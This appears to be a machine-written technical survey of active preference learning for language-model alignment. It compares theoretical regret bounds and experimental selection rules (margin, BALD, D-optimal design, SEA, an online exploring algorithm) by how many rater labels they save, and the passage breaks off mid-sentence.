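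ENPO's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, without the $e^{1/\beta}$ factor, but $T$ counts rounds rather than labels. Round $t$ needs about $t^3$ labels, because raters compare every response collected so far with $t$ fresh ones. A hundred rounds would take about 26 million labels. Halving the average gap takes four times as many rounds, and therefore about 256 times as many labels. XPO's bound requires only four times as many labels. Nan and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the batch sizes. A variant, BENPO, reduces the regret to order $\log T$, but it requires exact solutions to the game between the policies, which nobody can compute for a language model.

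Their experiments use DENPO, a version that replaces the search for an explorer with a substitute that takes little compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and repeated each run three times. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Default step size | Step size eight times larger |
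|---|---|---|
| INPO | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 26.8 ± 1.6 |
| DENPO | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

XPO scored 40.8 and the untrained model scored 28.6. DENPO does slightly worse than INPO at the default step size. Its advantage comes from tolerating larger steps, which ruin INPO's performance. The term that holds the policy in place could account for much of this tolerance, so the result is better evidence for stability than for exploration. The rater in these experiments was a reward model that gives each response a score, so its preferences can't form a cycle. The experiments therefore don't show how DENPO would handle cyclic preferences, the problem that motivated it.

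### What carries over to neural networks

XPO's theorem comes closest to applying, since it doesn't assume linear scores. It covers any finite set of policies that includes the best one, and a network with a finite number of possible weights qualifies. But an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has a $\log|\Pi|$ of up to 89 billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any amount of data a developer could afford to collect. Theorists usually respond that networks behave as if they were much simpler than their parameter count suggests, which may be true but isn't part of the proof.

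The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the exact minimum of the XPO objective in every round. The bonus makes that objective non-convex even for simple log-linear policies, so gradient descent may not reach the minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when passive exploration fails.

Du and colleagues prove results for neural networks, but only for two-layer networks with one layer fixed. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling need the exact probability of every plausible reward given the labels. An ensemble can only approximate that, and if its members all wrongly give a good response a very low score, that response will never reach a rater. More generally, Chen and colleagues write that sharp results on the data requirements of reinforcement learning exist only for relatively basic settings. Their book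 concentrates on problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

The negative results don't carry over completely either. Xie and colleagues' trap has a single prompt, so the learner can discover the better response only by sampling it. A language model trains on thousands of prompts. If labels on other prompts teach it that raters like worked examples, it may start writing them on this prompt too, without any bonus. Passive exploration can therefore succeed in a network when the missing response is good for the same reasons as responses raters have already seen, and is most likely to fail when it is good for a new reason.

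## Experiments that score comparisons before labelling

Language models break most of the assumptions in the theory, so only experiments can show whether a selection rule saves labels. In each experiment, researchers start with a pool of unlabeled comparisons, score each one with a selection rule and send the highest-scoring batch to the rater. They train the model on the new labels, usually together with all the earlier ones, and repeat until the labeling budget runs out. Then they run the same loop with randomly chosen batches and plot the performance of both models against the number of labels.

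The vertical distance between the two learning curves is the improvement in performance for the same number of labels. The horizontal distance is how many fewer labels are needed to reach the same performance, and it is hard to measure where the curve for random selection has almost levelled off.

Some researchers take the pool from a published dataset and hide each label until the rule picks that comparison. This gives them real human choices, but only on responses written before the experiment began. Others generate new pairs, often with the current policy, and have a model label them, because paying people to label dozens of repeated runs would be too expensive. None of the studies below tests a rule with both human raters and on-policy responses.

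### Pairs on which the policy is most confident

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first rules for choosing which pairs to label for DPO. The rule scores each response with DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and picks the pairs whose two scores differ most. These are the comparisons whose outcome the policy predicts most confidently.

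Labelling the pairs on which the policy's predictions are most confident is the reverse of what the Fisher information suggests, since $p(1-p)$ is smallest for such pairs. The argument for this rule is that DPO, like reward model training, makes its largest corrections when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If the policy gives the first response a probability $q$ of winning and the rater actually picks it with probability $p$, the average update is proportional to $q - p$. This is zero when the policy's predictions are accurate, because $q$ then equals $p$. When the policy knows nothing about the rater, $p$ is about one half on average whatever $q$ is, so the most confident predictions give the largest updates. The rule should therefore work early in training and become less useful as the predictions improve.

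Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that completes film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 4,000 review prompts or 2,048 summary prompts. The rule picked 128 pairs, GPT-4 labelled them, and training restarted from the initial parameters with all the labels so far. A second version first kept only the prompts with the highest *entropy*, meaning those to which the policy's responses varied most. The researchers repeated every run with nine random seeds.

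With 768 labels on the film reviews, the trained policy beat the starting model 88% of the time under random selection, 90% under the margin rule and 92% with the entropy filter added. With 512 labels on the summaries, the policies beat human-written summaries 56%, 60% and 59% of the time, in the same order. The paper reports an average improvement of 1 to 6%, meaning percentage points.

On the reviews, the filtered rule reached 89% with 512 labels, slightly more than random selection reached with 768, so its data efficiency gain is about 1.5. On the summaries, the margin rule needed 256 labels to match random selection with 512. That would be a gain of 2, but the estimate is uncertain because random selection improved by only one point between 256 and 512 labels, and the standard errors are also about one point.

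The methods performed about equally after the first batch, as expected, because the policy is identical to the reference policy before training and every margin is zero. In later rounds, the margin rule found many pairs on which the policy was confidently wrong, as intended. The entropy filter is harder to justify. For the summaries, it required sampling eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts to choose 128 comparisons, or 512 responses per label, and the final result was no better than with the margin alone.

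### Prompts whose best response is in doubt

The margin rule can select comparisons to correct mistakes even about responses that no good policy would give. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) look for prompts on which the policy may be missing a better response. Their method estimates the probability that each response beats a randomly drawn one, with an upper and a lower bound. It scores a prompt by the highest upper bound among its responses minus the highest lower bound.

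Suppose one prompt has a response A with bounds of 0.60 and 0.70 and a response B with bounds of 0.20 and 0.65. The prompt scores 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. B's estimate is very uncertain, but that matters little because B is unlikely to be much better than A. A second prompt has a response C with bounds of 0.40 and 0.80 and a response D with bounds of 0.50 and 0.60. It scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the method picks this prompt. The rater then compares C, which has the highest upper bound, with a random alternative.

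For problems with $d$ linear features, Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks like $d/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with one-dimensional prompts and responses, choosing both the prompt and the response gave lower regret than choosing only the response.

A language model doesn't provide the bounds directly, so Mehta and colleagues estimate them with *dropout*. They switch off random parts of the network and measure how much the predicted probabilities vary. On about 20,000 trivia questions, the variation was largest for wrong answers, so it carries some information about what the model knows. In each round, the method picks 32 of 96 prompts, GPT-4o-mini labels the pairs, and the policy takes one DPO step.

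The experiments cover eight combinations of three models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with four datasets. The method usually outperformed random selection in the later part of training. Mehta and colleagues claim an improvement of over 13% in their introduction, but they present the results as curves, without a table to support that number, and call them somewhat noisy, with high standard errors. The language-model tests also omit the third method used in the simulation. The baseline draws both responses at random, while the new method always includes a response that may be unusually good, so some of the new method's lead could come from better responses in the training data rather than from better prompts.

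The same paper tests a variant on recorded labels, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 100,000 training samples. On Anthropic's dialogues and a dataset of Reddit comments, the variant finished ahead of random selection and of a rule that picks the prompts with the most variable log-probabilities. These results were also noisy.

### Why a batch needs diversity

Both methods score each candidate separately and take the highest scorers, which can fill a batch with near-copies. Suppose a pool contains 300 near-copies of one comparison, whose score gap has a variance of 4, and 300 unrelated comparisons with a variance of 3 each. All the outcomes are close to even, so each label carries a quarter of a unit of information about its gap. One label on a near-copy lowers the variance for all the copies to $4/(1 + 0.25 \times 4) = 2$, and a second lowers it to 1.33. After the first label, labelling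 any unrelated comparison is more informative than labelling another copy, but a developer who ranks the pool once and takes the top 300 selects only the near-copies.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested BALD, the disagreement rule of Houlsby and colleagues. In batches of 320 comparisons, only about 70% of the prompts that BALD picked were distinct, and on Reddit summaries the rule did no better than random selection. According to Melo and colleagues, Gleave and Irving reported the same result in 2022, in the first attempt to use BALD to choose preference comparisons.

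BatchBALD would solve the problem in principle by scoring the batch jointly, but 320 yes-or-no labels have $2^{320}$ possible outcomes, and even approximations are expensive. Melo and colleagues instead add a cheap diversity term to BALD. Their method, BAL-PM, builds the batch one comparison at a time and always takes the one with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \gamma\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

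Here $U$ is the BALD score, which comes from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, measured in the language model's representation space, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the prompts already chosen in that neighbourhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 0.01$ and $d = 1$, the first chosen neighbour lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. Only the counts change while the batch fills up, so the computation stays small.

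The labels are human choices from the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues. Melo and colleagues count 92,858 comparisons in the project's training files, more than the 64,832 reported in the original paper, and acquired labels for about 24,000 of them in each run. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, a data efficiency gain of 1.5. The saving was 31 to 33% when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. When they tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles, the saving was 68%, a gain of 3.1.

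The larger gain on news fits the theory that random selection is hard to beat on average when the test comparisons come from the same distribution as the pool, but not necessarily when they don't. A random sample of this pool contains mostly posts about relationships, which are of limited use for judging news summaries. BALD without the diversity term also beat random selection on news.

In further tests, BAL-PM did worse when either of its two terms was removed. Removing the diversity term leaves only BALD. Replacing the BALD score with the total uncertainty of the prediction, which includes the raters' own inconsistency, made the results much worse. This is direct evidence, on human labels, for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Melo and colleagues also tried three rules that make BALD's batches more varied by picking comparisons at random, favouring those with higher scores.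 BAL-PM did better than all three.

The saving would probably be smaller in practice. The pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt appears more than six times on average. A developer who generates one pair for each new prompt has no exact repeats to avoid, although some prompts will still be similar. The experiments also used 33,083 labeled comparisons for validation, more than the rule selected. Random selection also used this data to decide when to stop training, but only the selection rules had settings to tune on it.

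The measure of success is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. It improves with better-calibrated probabilities as well as with correct rankings. Melo and colleagues leave the effect on a trained policy to future work, so training a policy may not take a third fewer labels, even though training the reward model did.

### Fisher information in the last layer

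These papers reported the first round of tests on language models. Much of the later work changed how the rule measures information. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton return to D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Because a reward model is linear only in its last layer, they treat the inputs to that layer as the features. They use the current reward model's predictions for $p$, and recompute both the features and the predictions after each batch.

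Finding the best batch exactly would mean searching an enormous number of subsets. Shen, Sun and Ton use a shortcut. They compute the information matrix $M$ as if every comparison in the pool had a label, then rank the comparisons by how much the determinant depends on each one, which is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$$

This ranks each candidate only once, but it still discourages repeats. If the pool contains 100 near-copies of a comparison, all of them contribute to $M$, and none can score more than about 0.01. A comparison unlike all the others can score close to 1. However, a nonsensical comparison can also score highly because it is unlike the others. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM may likewise favour nonsensical prompts if they are scattered across the representation space.

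Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label. They used Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with responses from two Gemma models and one Llama 3 model, all with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of human raters. In each round, a rule could choose among 22,500 pairs, from 500 prompts with ten responses each. The researchers then used the labelling model to judge how well the reward model trained on the chosen pairs ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

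The D-optimal rule and a version that takes earlier labels into account performed better and varied less between runs than the alternatives, which included Muldrew's margin rule, BatchBALD, choosing the closest pairs, and a design that omits $p(1-p)$. The margin rule's earlier success was in choosing labels for a policy trained with DPO, so the two results don't contradict each other. Confident mistakes may be useful for correcting a policy but inefficient for fitting a separate reward model.

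Among batch sizes from 125 to 1,000 labels, the D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Retraining took only a few minutes because the reward model was a small network on fixed representations. Frequent updates would take much more compute for a developer who trains the full model.

Shen, Sun and Ton also let the rules pair responses to different prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater can judge whether one response suits its prompt better than another response suits a different prompt. The 5,000 responses in a round then form about 12.5 million pairs, and the rules chose from a random 20,000 of them. Comparisons across prompts improved efficiency in most cases, most of all for the rule that picks the closest pairs.

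That result may depend on the simulated rater. A reward model can score any response on the same scale, but a person would have to read two prompts and might struggle to say whether a reply about a broken phone is better than one about a family quarrel. DPO can't directly use labels that compare responses to different prompts, because the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

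### Scoring the change in the policy

Other rules score a comparison by how its label would change the policy. The DPO update depends on which response wins, which nobody knows before the rater answers. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers both possible updates. It scores each pair with a *Sharpe ratio*, which investors use to compare an asset's average return with its variability. In this method, the ratio is the average size of the two possible updates divided by their standard deviation. One version treats both outcomes as equally likely, and another weights them by the policy's prediction.

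A high ratio means that the update will be about the same size whichever response wins. If the policy gives both responses a 50% chance, DPO scales the update by 0.5 either way, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. If the policy gives the first response 95%, the factor is 0.05 or 0.95. With equally likely outcomes, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the ratio is only 1.1. On this arithmetic the rule prefers close pairs, the opposite of the margin rule. It could also give a very high ratio to two paraphrases that produce almost no update, because dividing one size by another removes the overall scale.

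Belakaria and colleagues used Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit comments. They report that using less than 18% of the available comparisons gave win rates 5% higher than the baseline's in the best case, so the typical gain was smaller.

ActiveDPO, which Lin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, applies optimal design to the policy's gradient. It represents each pair by the direction in which a label would push the policy's parameters, and picks the pairs whose directions earlier labels have covered least. The score has the same form as the standard error $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, with the gradient in place of a fixed feature difference. Because the gradient changes with the policy, the method avoids one of the linear theory's unrealistic assumptions, that features stay fixed.

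Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, extended this approach to developers who want separate labels for several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each goal needs its own label, so 1,800 labels cover only 360 pairs if a developer wants all of five goals labeled. Their method, OGC-DPO, therefore chooses which goal to ask about as well as which pair. The score for pair $z$ and goal $k$ is

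$$|q(z) - p_k(z)|\;\sqrt{\phi(z)^\top V_k^{-1}\phi(z)}$$

where $q$ is the policy's probability that the first response wins, $p_k$ is a separate model's estimate of what the rater would say about goal $k$, and $\phi$ is the normalised direction of the update. The matrix $V_k$ records the directions covered by earlier labels for that goal. OGC-DPO updates it after every pick, which lowers the scores of similar pairs before the batch is complete.

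Suppose the policy gives a response a 90% chance of winning. If the estimate for helpfulness is 85%, a helpfulness label would probably change little. If the estimate for harmlessness is 20%, the difference is 70 percentage points, and a harmlessness label is likely to correct the policy. The two goals often conflict, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both more helpful and more harmful. Some earlier methods discard these pairs, but Vu and colleagues found that this can remove useful labels and make the policy worse.

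The factor $|q - p_k|$ also corrects the margin rule. If nothing is known about the rater, $p_k$ is 0.5 and the factor grows with the policy's confidence, as in the rule of Muldrew and colleagues. As $p_k$ becomes more accurate, pairs on which the policy is confident and right receive low scores. But $p_k$ is still an uncertain estimate. When plausible reward models give different predictions, as they did for the short answer and the thorough one, their average can match the policy's prediction and make the score zero, even though a label would be informative.

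Vu and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets with two, four and five goals. Each method received 300 labels in each of six rounds, on pairs the current policy had just generated. The rater also assigned numerical rewards, so it was evidently simulated. OGC-DPO had a higher average reward than random selection in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was large in some cases with two goals, such as 10.72 against 9.37 for the largest model. With four or five goals, the difference was often comparable to the reported standard deviations, which measure variation across repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs.

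In the same tests, ActiveDPO did worse than random selection in seven of the nine combinations, tied in one and did better in one. The APO method of Das and colleagues did better than random selection in four and worse in five. Neither method was designed to divide labels among several goals, and the developers of a competing method ran the tests, so the tests aren't a fair trial of either method in its original setting. They do show that a selection rule can do worse than random selection when the task changes.

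### Comparing the savings

In the results table, "recorded" means the labels came with a published dataset, and "model" means a model supplied them during the experiment. The gains for Muldrew's rule are estimates from the reported win rates.

| Study | What the rule favours | Source of labels | Labels per run | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Confident predictions, with or without an entropy filter | Model | 512 to 768 | Win rate 2 to 4 points higher at the end; gain of about 1.5 to 2 |
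| Mehta and colleagues, new responses | Prompts whose best response is in doubt | Model | Thousands | Usually ahead late in training; "over 13%" claimed |
| Mehta and colleagues, existing responses | The same, for existing pairs | Recorded | 100,000 | Ahead on two datasets, with noisy results |
| Melo and colleagues | Ensemble disagreement and unusual prompts | Recorded, human | About 24,000 | Gain of 1.5 on Reddit and 3.1 on news |
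| Shen, Sun and Ton | Fisher information in the last layer | Model | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | Best of eight rules; no saving stated |
| Belakaria and colleagues | Updates of predictable size | Recorded | Under 18% of the data | Win rate up to 5% higher |
| Vu and colleagues, OGC-DPO | Expected change for each goal | Model | 1,800 | Higher average reward in 9 of 9 settings |
| ActiveDPO, as tested by Vu and colleagues | New update directions | Model | 1,800 | Lower average reward in 7 of 9 settings |

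The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the studies use different measures and later tests did not always reproduce an advantage over random selection. Most of the papers report better performance at a fixed budget, and only Melo and colleagues report a saving in labels. Their study also provides the clearest evidence from human choices, although that evidence covers only the reward model.

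At the $2.58 per label estimated earlier, a third of 24,000 labels would cost about $21,000, or $74,000 if experts provided them. Each run took about a day on one GPU, so at that scale computation costs much less than labels. The 256 labels that the margin rule may have saved on summaries would have cost $660.

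## Experiments that explore while the model is trained

Most of those experiments collected labels in a few rounds and restarted training after each round. The theory of exploration instead describes updating the model after every small batch of labels and using the updated model to choose the next batch. Three studies have done this over tens of thousands of labels, all with simulated raters.

### A fixed language model and a learning reward model

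In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and a rule selected two of them for the rater. They trained the reward model further after every 32 labels. In place of policy training, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. To test the reward model, the rater compared each chosen response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

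They compared four rules:

- *Passive exploration* sends the rater two random responses.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- *Infomax* picks the pair whose predicted chance of winning varies most across an ensemble.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws two members of the ensemble and sends the favourite response of each.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this happened because it kept refining its estimates of responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor.

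The ensemble is the simplest kind of *epistemic neural network*, a network that takes a random index $z$ as an extra input and returns a score $r(x,y \mid z)$. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible reward function. In an ensemble, $z$ is the member's number. The ensemble here had ten members, all small networks that took the output of Gemini Nano's last layer as input. Training pulled each network toward its own random starting weights, which kept the ten from becoming alike. Using more than ten members brought little further improvement.

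Predictions about single labels can't show whether such a network separates uncertainty about raters' preferences from randomness in their choices. In the earlier example, models A and B gave the short answer a 90% and a 10% chance of being preferred to the thorough one. Their average is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. But two raters labeling the pair would agree half the time if each choice were a coin toss, and 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) if either model were right. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also tested predictions about several labels at once. The ensemble and a single reward model did about equally well on single labels, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels together.

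They also followed one comparison in which the rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. Under double Thompson sampling, the ensemble at times predicted the wrong preference, but its confidence interval still included the right one, and its prediction was correct after 40,000 labels. Boltzmann exploration, which does not estimate uncertainty, never corrected the same mistake.

Some details of the setup may inflate the tenfold saving. Each reward model trained only on its latest 3,200 labels, so the passive learner couldn't reuse most of its 30,000. Every learning curve also levelled off, because small networks on fixed features have limited capacity. Near a plateau, even a slightly better reward model counts as a large saving in labels.

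### Training the policy in the same loop

A reward model can only choose among the responses that the language model writes. Liu and colleagues therefore trained both models in their method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment). They started from three Pythia language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, that could already summarise Reddit posts. The rater was a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, which always chose the response it scored higher. Each run had 50,000 prompts and at most 50,000 labels.

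For each prompt, the current policy generates 20 summaries. SEA chooses the first response by Thompson sampling: it draws one of 20 ensemble members at random and takes the summary that member scores highest. The second response is the summary with the largest variance in its predicted chance of beating the first. This pairs a response that is probably good with an informative one. SEA uses this version when the raters are paid. When users will read the responses, it chooses the second by Thompson sampling too.

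After each batch of 128 comparisons, SEA updates the ensemble and trains the policy with DPO or a similar method. After the first 1,000 labels, ensemble members also supply about 30% of the labels used to train the policy. These labels need no annotator, and they train the policy to write responses that individual members score highly, which gives Thompson sampling better candidates.

Online training with random pairs beat offline training at every model size, and SEA beat both. With DPO, random pairs needed two to five times as many labels as SEA to reach the same win rates. Both methods learned online, so online training doesn't explain this difference. Exploration explains only part of it, because SEA also used the free labels. In tests on the smallest model, SEA beat random pairs without those labels and improved further with them.

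Liu and colleagues also tested a version similar to the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues, with a reward model used for exploration and a fixed policy. This version stopped improving once the reward model converged. The versions that also trained the policy could keep finding better responses.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of exploration rules gave a different order from the earlier study. SEA's combination produced the best final policy, followed by picking the most uncertain pair and then double Thompson sampling. During training, double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best responses, and picking the most uncertain pair showed the worst. Liu and colleagues point out that double Thompson sampling tends to show two similarly good responses, which produce small DPO updates. This drawback didn't exist in the experiment with Gemini Nano, because no policy learned from the pairs.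 The best rule evidently depends on whether the comparisons are also used to train the policy.

The methods compared with SEA were less consistent. The margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues saved many labels with the smallest model but did no better than random pairs with the largest. XPO, the optimistic version of DPO, helped slightly at the smallest size and did worse than random pairs at the larger ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the rater with GPT-4o-mini, whose choices are less predictable, the margin rule improved quickly at first but ended up worse than random pairs, while XPO ended up better than random pairs. SEA did best with both raters, though each result is based on three runs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a later test of the margin rule in online DPO, also found that it was hard to improve on random selection.

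*AERO* (2026) chooses a pair for the rater as SEA does, but first removes pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty, measured by the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. In the earlier table, a cutoff between 0.469 bits and 1 bit would remove only the paraphrase. If no pair remains, *AERO* skips the prompt.

### Google DeepMind's online algorithm

Asghari and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment with Gemini Nano, report the largest saving so far. Their policy was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had learned from written examples but not from preferences. The 200,000 training prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, a much wider range than Reddit summaries.

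The simulated rater was a reward model that Google had built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and then chose between them at random, using Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the response it had scored lower. Asghari and colleagues used a rater much larger than the policy because people's preferences may also be more complex than anything the learner can represent.

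After each batch of 64 labels, the online algorithm updates the reward model, and the policy then learns from it. For a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the policy's update is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta D(\theta)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ wins. Leave out $\epsilon$ for the moment. If the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance, the signal is 0.3, and the update makes $y$ more likely. The algorithm also processes the same pair in reverse order, where the signal is −0.3 and makes $y'$ less likely. A pair with even odds produces no signal at all.

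The last term limits how fast the policy moves. $D$ measures its distance from an *anchor*, a running average of the policy's own recent parameters. Standard RLHF penalises distance from the supervised model, which limits how far the policy can go. An anchor that follows the policy lets it move a long way in small steps. This suits online collection, because new labels can correct the reward model as the policy changes.

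The policy trains on more pairs than the rater sees. For each prompt, it learns from the labelled pair and also from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the sixteen the policy wrote. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to 64 more prompts, which have no labels.

### The small positive constant

Without the constant $\epsilon$, the policy improves for a while during online training and then collapses. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms have the same problem. A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but in their tests both remedies gave a worse policy than adding the constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge". If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the signals in the example would be 0.35 and −0.25.

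It isn't obvious why this should help. If the responses came from the policy's full distribution, a constant would make no difference on average, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

But when the policy writes responses for the rater, it picks each token from only the five most likely ones. The gradient averaged over those five is $\nabla_\theta \log S$, where $S$ is their total probability. The constant therefore raises $S$ and makes every other token less likely. This could explain its effect, because a negative signal lowers the probability of a response without controlling where that probability goes, and some may go to tokens that make no sense in context. The constant moves probability back toward text that the policy was already likely to write.

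### The hundred-member ensemble

The exploring version of the algorithm keeps the main reward model for training the policy and adds an epistemic neural network to choose the comparisons. At index 0, this network outputs the main model's score. Each index from 1 to 100 also uses a pair of small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. These small networks share the main model's lower layers and together add less than 5% to its parameters.

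The fixed random networks keep the members' predictions different where labels are missing. Suppose the true score gap in some kind of comparison is 0.3, and two members' fixed networks give gaps of 0.8 and −0.5. After enough labels, the trained networks learn to add −0.5 and 0.8 respectively, so both members predict 0.3. For an unfamiliar kind of comparison, the trained networks haven't learned to make these corrections, so the members' predictions still differ.

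The rater then labels the pair with the largest variance across the members. Asghari and colleagues call this *information-directed exploration*, but unlike information-directed sampling it doesn't weigh information against regret. It is the same rule as infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the experiment with Gemini Nano. In that experiment, infomax chose among 100 candidates from a policy that never improved, and it wasted labels on responses already known to be poor. The rule may succeed here because it chooses among sixteen candidates from the current policy, which gradually stops writing poor responses.

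Asghari and colleagues took their examples of informative pairs from the ensemble before it was trained on any labels. For a question about why the US government restricted private gold holdings in 1933, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences. In the most informative pair, both responses gave the same answer but supported it differently. An ensemble with random weights contains no information about raters, so the rule mostly selects pairs of responses that the language model represents differently. In the tests by Shen and colleagues on fixed datasets, choosing dissimilar pairs did little for models with a billion parameters or more. Any larger benefit must come later, once training on labels has made the members' predictions agree on the differences they have learned.

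### Online training and exploration

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploring algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This win rate averages the rater's probabilities of preferring the model's response to the supervised model's on 1,000 new prompts. At the earlier estimate of $2.58 per label, the 180,000 labels saved would have cost about $464,000.

This tenfold gain comes from both online training and exploration. To separate their effects, Asghari and colleagues tested four algorithms, each a modification of the one before.

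| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| Offline to periodic | The rater sees responses from a newer policy after every 25,600 labels. |
| Periodic to online | The rater sees responses from a newer policy after every 64 labels. Training continues instead of restarting. The policy also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, from unlabelled prompts and with the positive constant. |
| Online to exploring | The rater sees the pair with the largest variance instead of a random pair. Small networks replace the reward model's linear last layer. |

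All three alternatives to offline RLHF did much better than it, and the exploring algorithm did best. The last step, to the exploring algorithm, best isolates the effect of a selection rule. The new type of last layer probably didn't matter, because it gave no improvement in the other algorithms. But the policy also trains directly on whichever pair the rater labelled, so the rule changes the policy's training pairs as well as the labels. Part of the improvement may come from more varied pairs.

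The step from periodic to online RLHF changes too many things at once to show how much continuous collection helps. Some of these changes need no new labels. For example, a developer using offline RLHF could also train the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses. Asghari and colleagues may have tried this, since they developed each algorithm by trial and error. The comparison at 20,000 labels also cannot show what periodic collection contributes, because periodic RLHF is the same as offline RLHF until the first round ends at 25,600 labels.

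Gains from successive changes multiply, so if exploration accounted for a factor of two to five of the tenfold reduction in data here, as it did for SEA compared with random pairs, online training and the other changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five. The experiments differ too much for this to be more than a rough guide, but it suggests that a developer who adds a selection rule to an existing online pipeline shouldn't expect the full reduction.

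The reward model was also important. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from labels, as DPO does, and the best version they found did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm. A reward model can score thousands of responses that no rater has seen, so each label influences much more of the policy's training.

The same simulated rater supplied the labels and graded the final policies. If the rater has a quirk, such as a preference for a certain layout, an algorithm that learns the quirk faster gets a higher win rate without producing better responses. Both earlier studies also graded their policies with the same rater that had supplied the labels. A large gain in one of these experiments therefore means that the method quickly learned the simulated rater's preferences, including any quirks.

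The 20,000 labels also leave out the judgements the rater made for evaluation. Asghari and colleagues used another 1,000 prompts to tune each algorithm and to choose the best version of the offline policy. With 200,000 labels, offline training takes 3,125 batches, and they saved the policy every 160 batches. Comparing the roughly 20 saved versions on those prompts takes about 20,000 judgements, as many as the exploring algorithm used for training. A simulated rater provides these for free, as exact probabilities. A developer who relies on people would have to pay for the judgements or tune less carefully.

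Updating after every 64 labels also requires raters who answer promptly. With 64 people on call and five minutes per comparison, collecting 20,000 labels in 313 batches would take about 26 hours. With a vendor that delivers one batch a week, it would take about six years. Asghari and colleagues tested no batch sizes between 64 and 25,600 labels, the range in which many developers could realistically work.

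The exploring algorithm chooses the pair of responses but not the prompt, so its 20,000 labels cover a random tenth of the training prompts. Melo and colleagues saved labels largely by favouring unusual prompts. Choosing both the prompt and the pair might save more labels than choosing either alone, but some of the savings could overlap.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues expect the gain to keep growing. They project that a million labels would let their algorithm match offline RLHF with a billion, a gain of 1,000. To get this number, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

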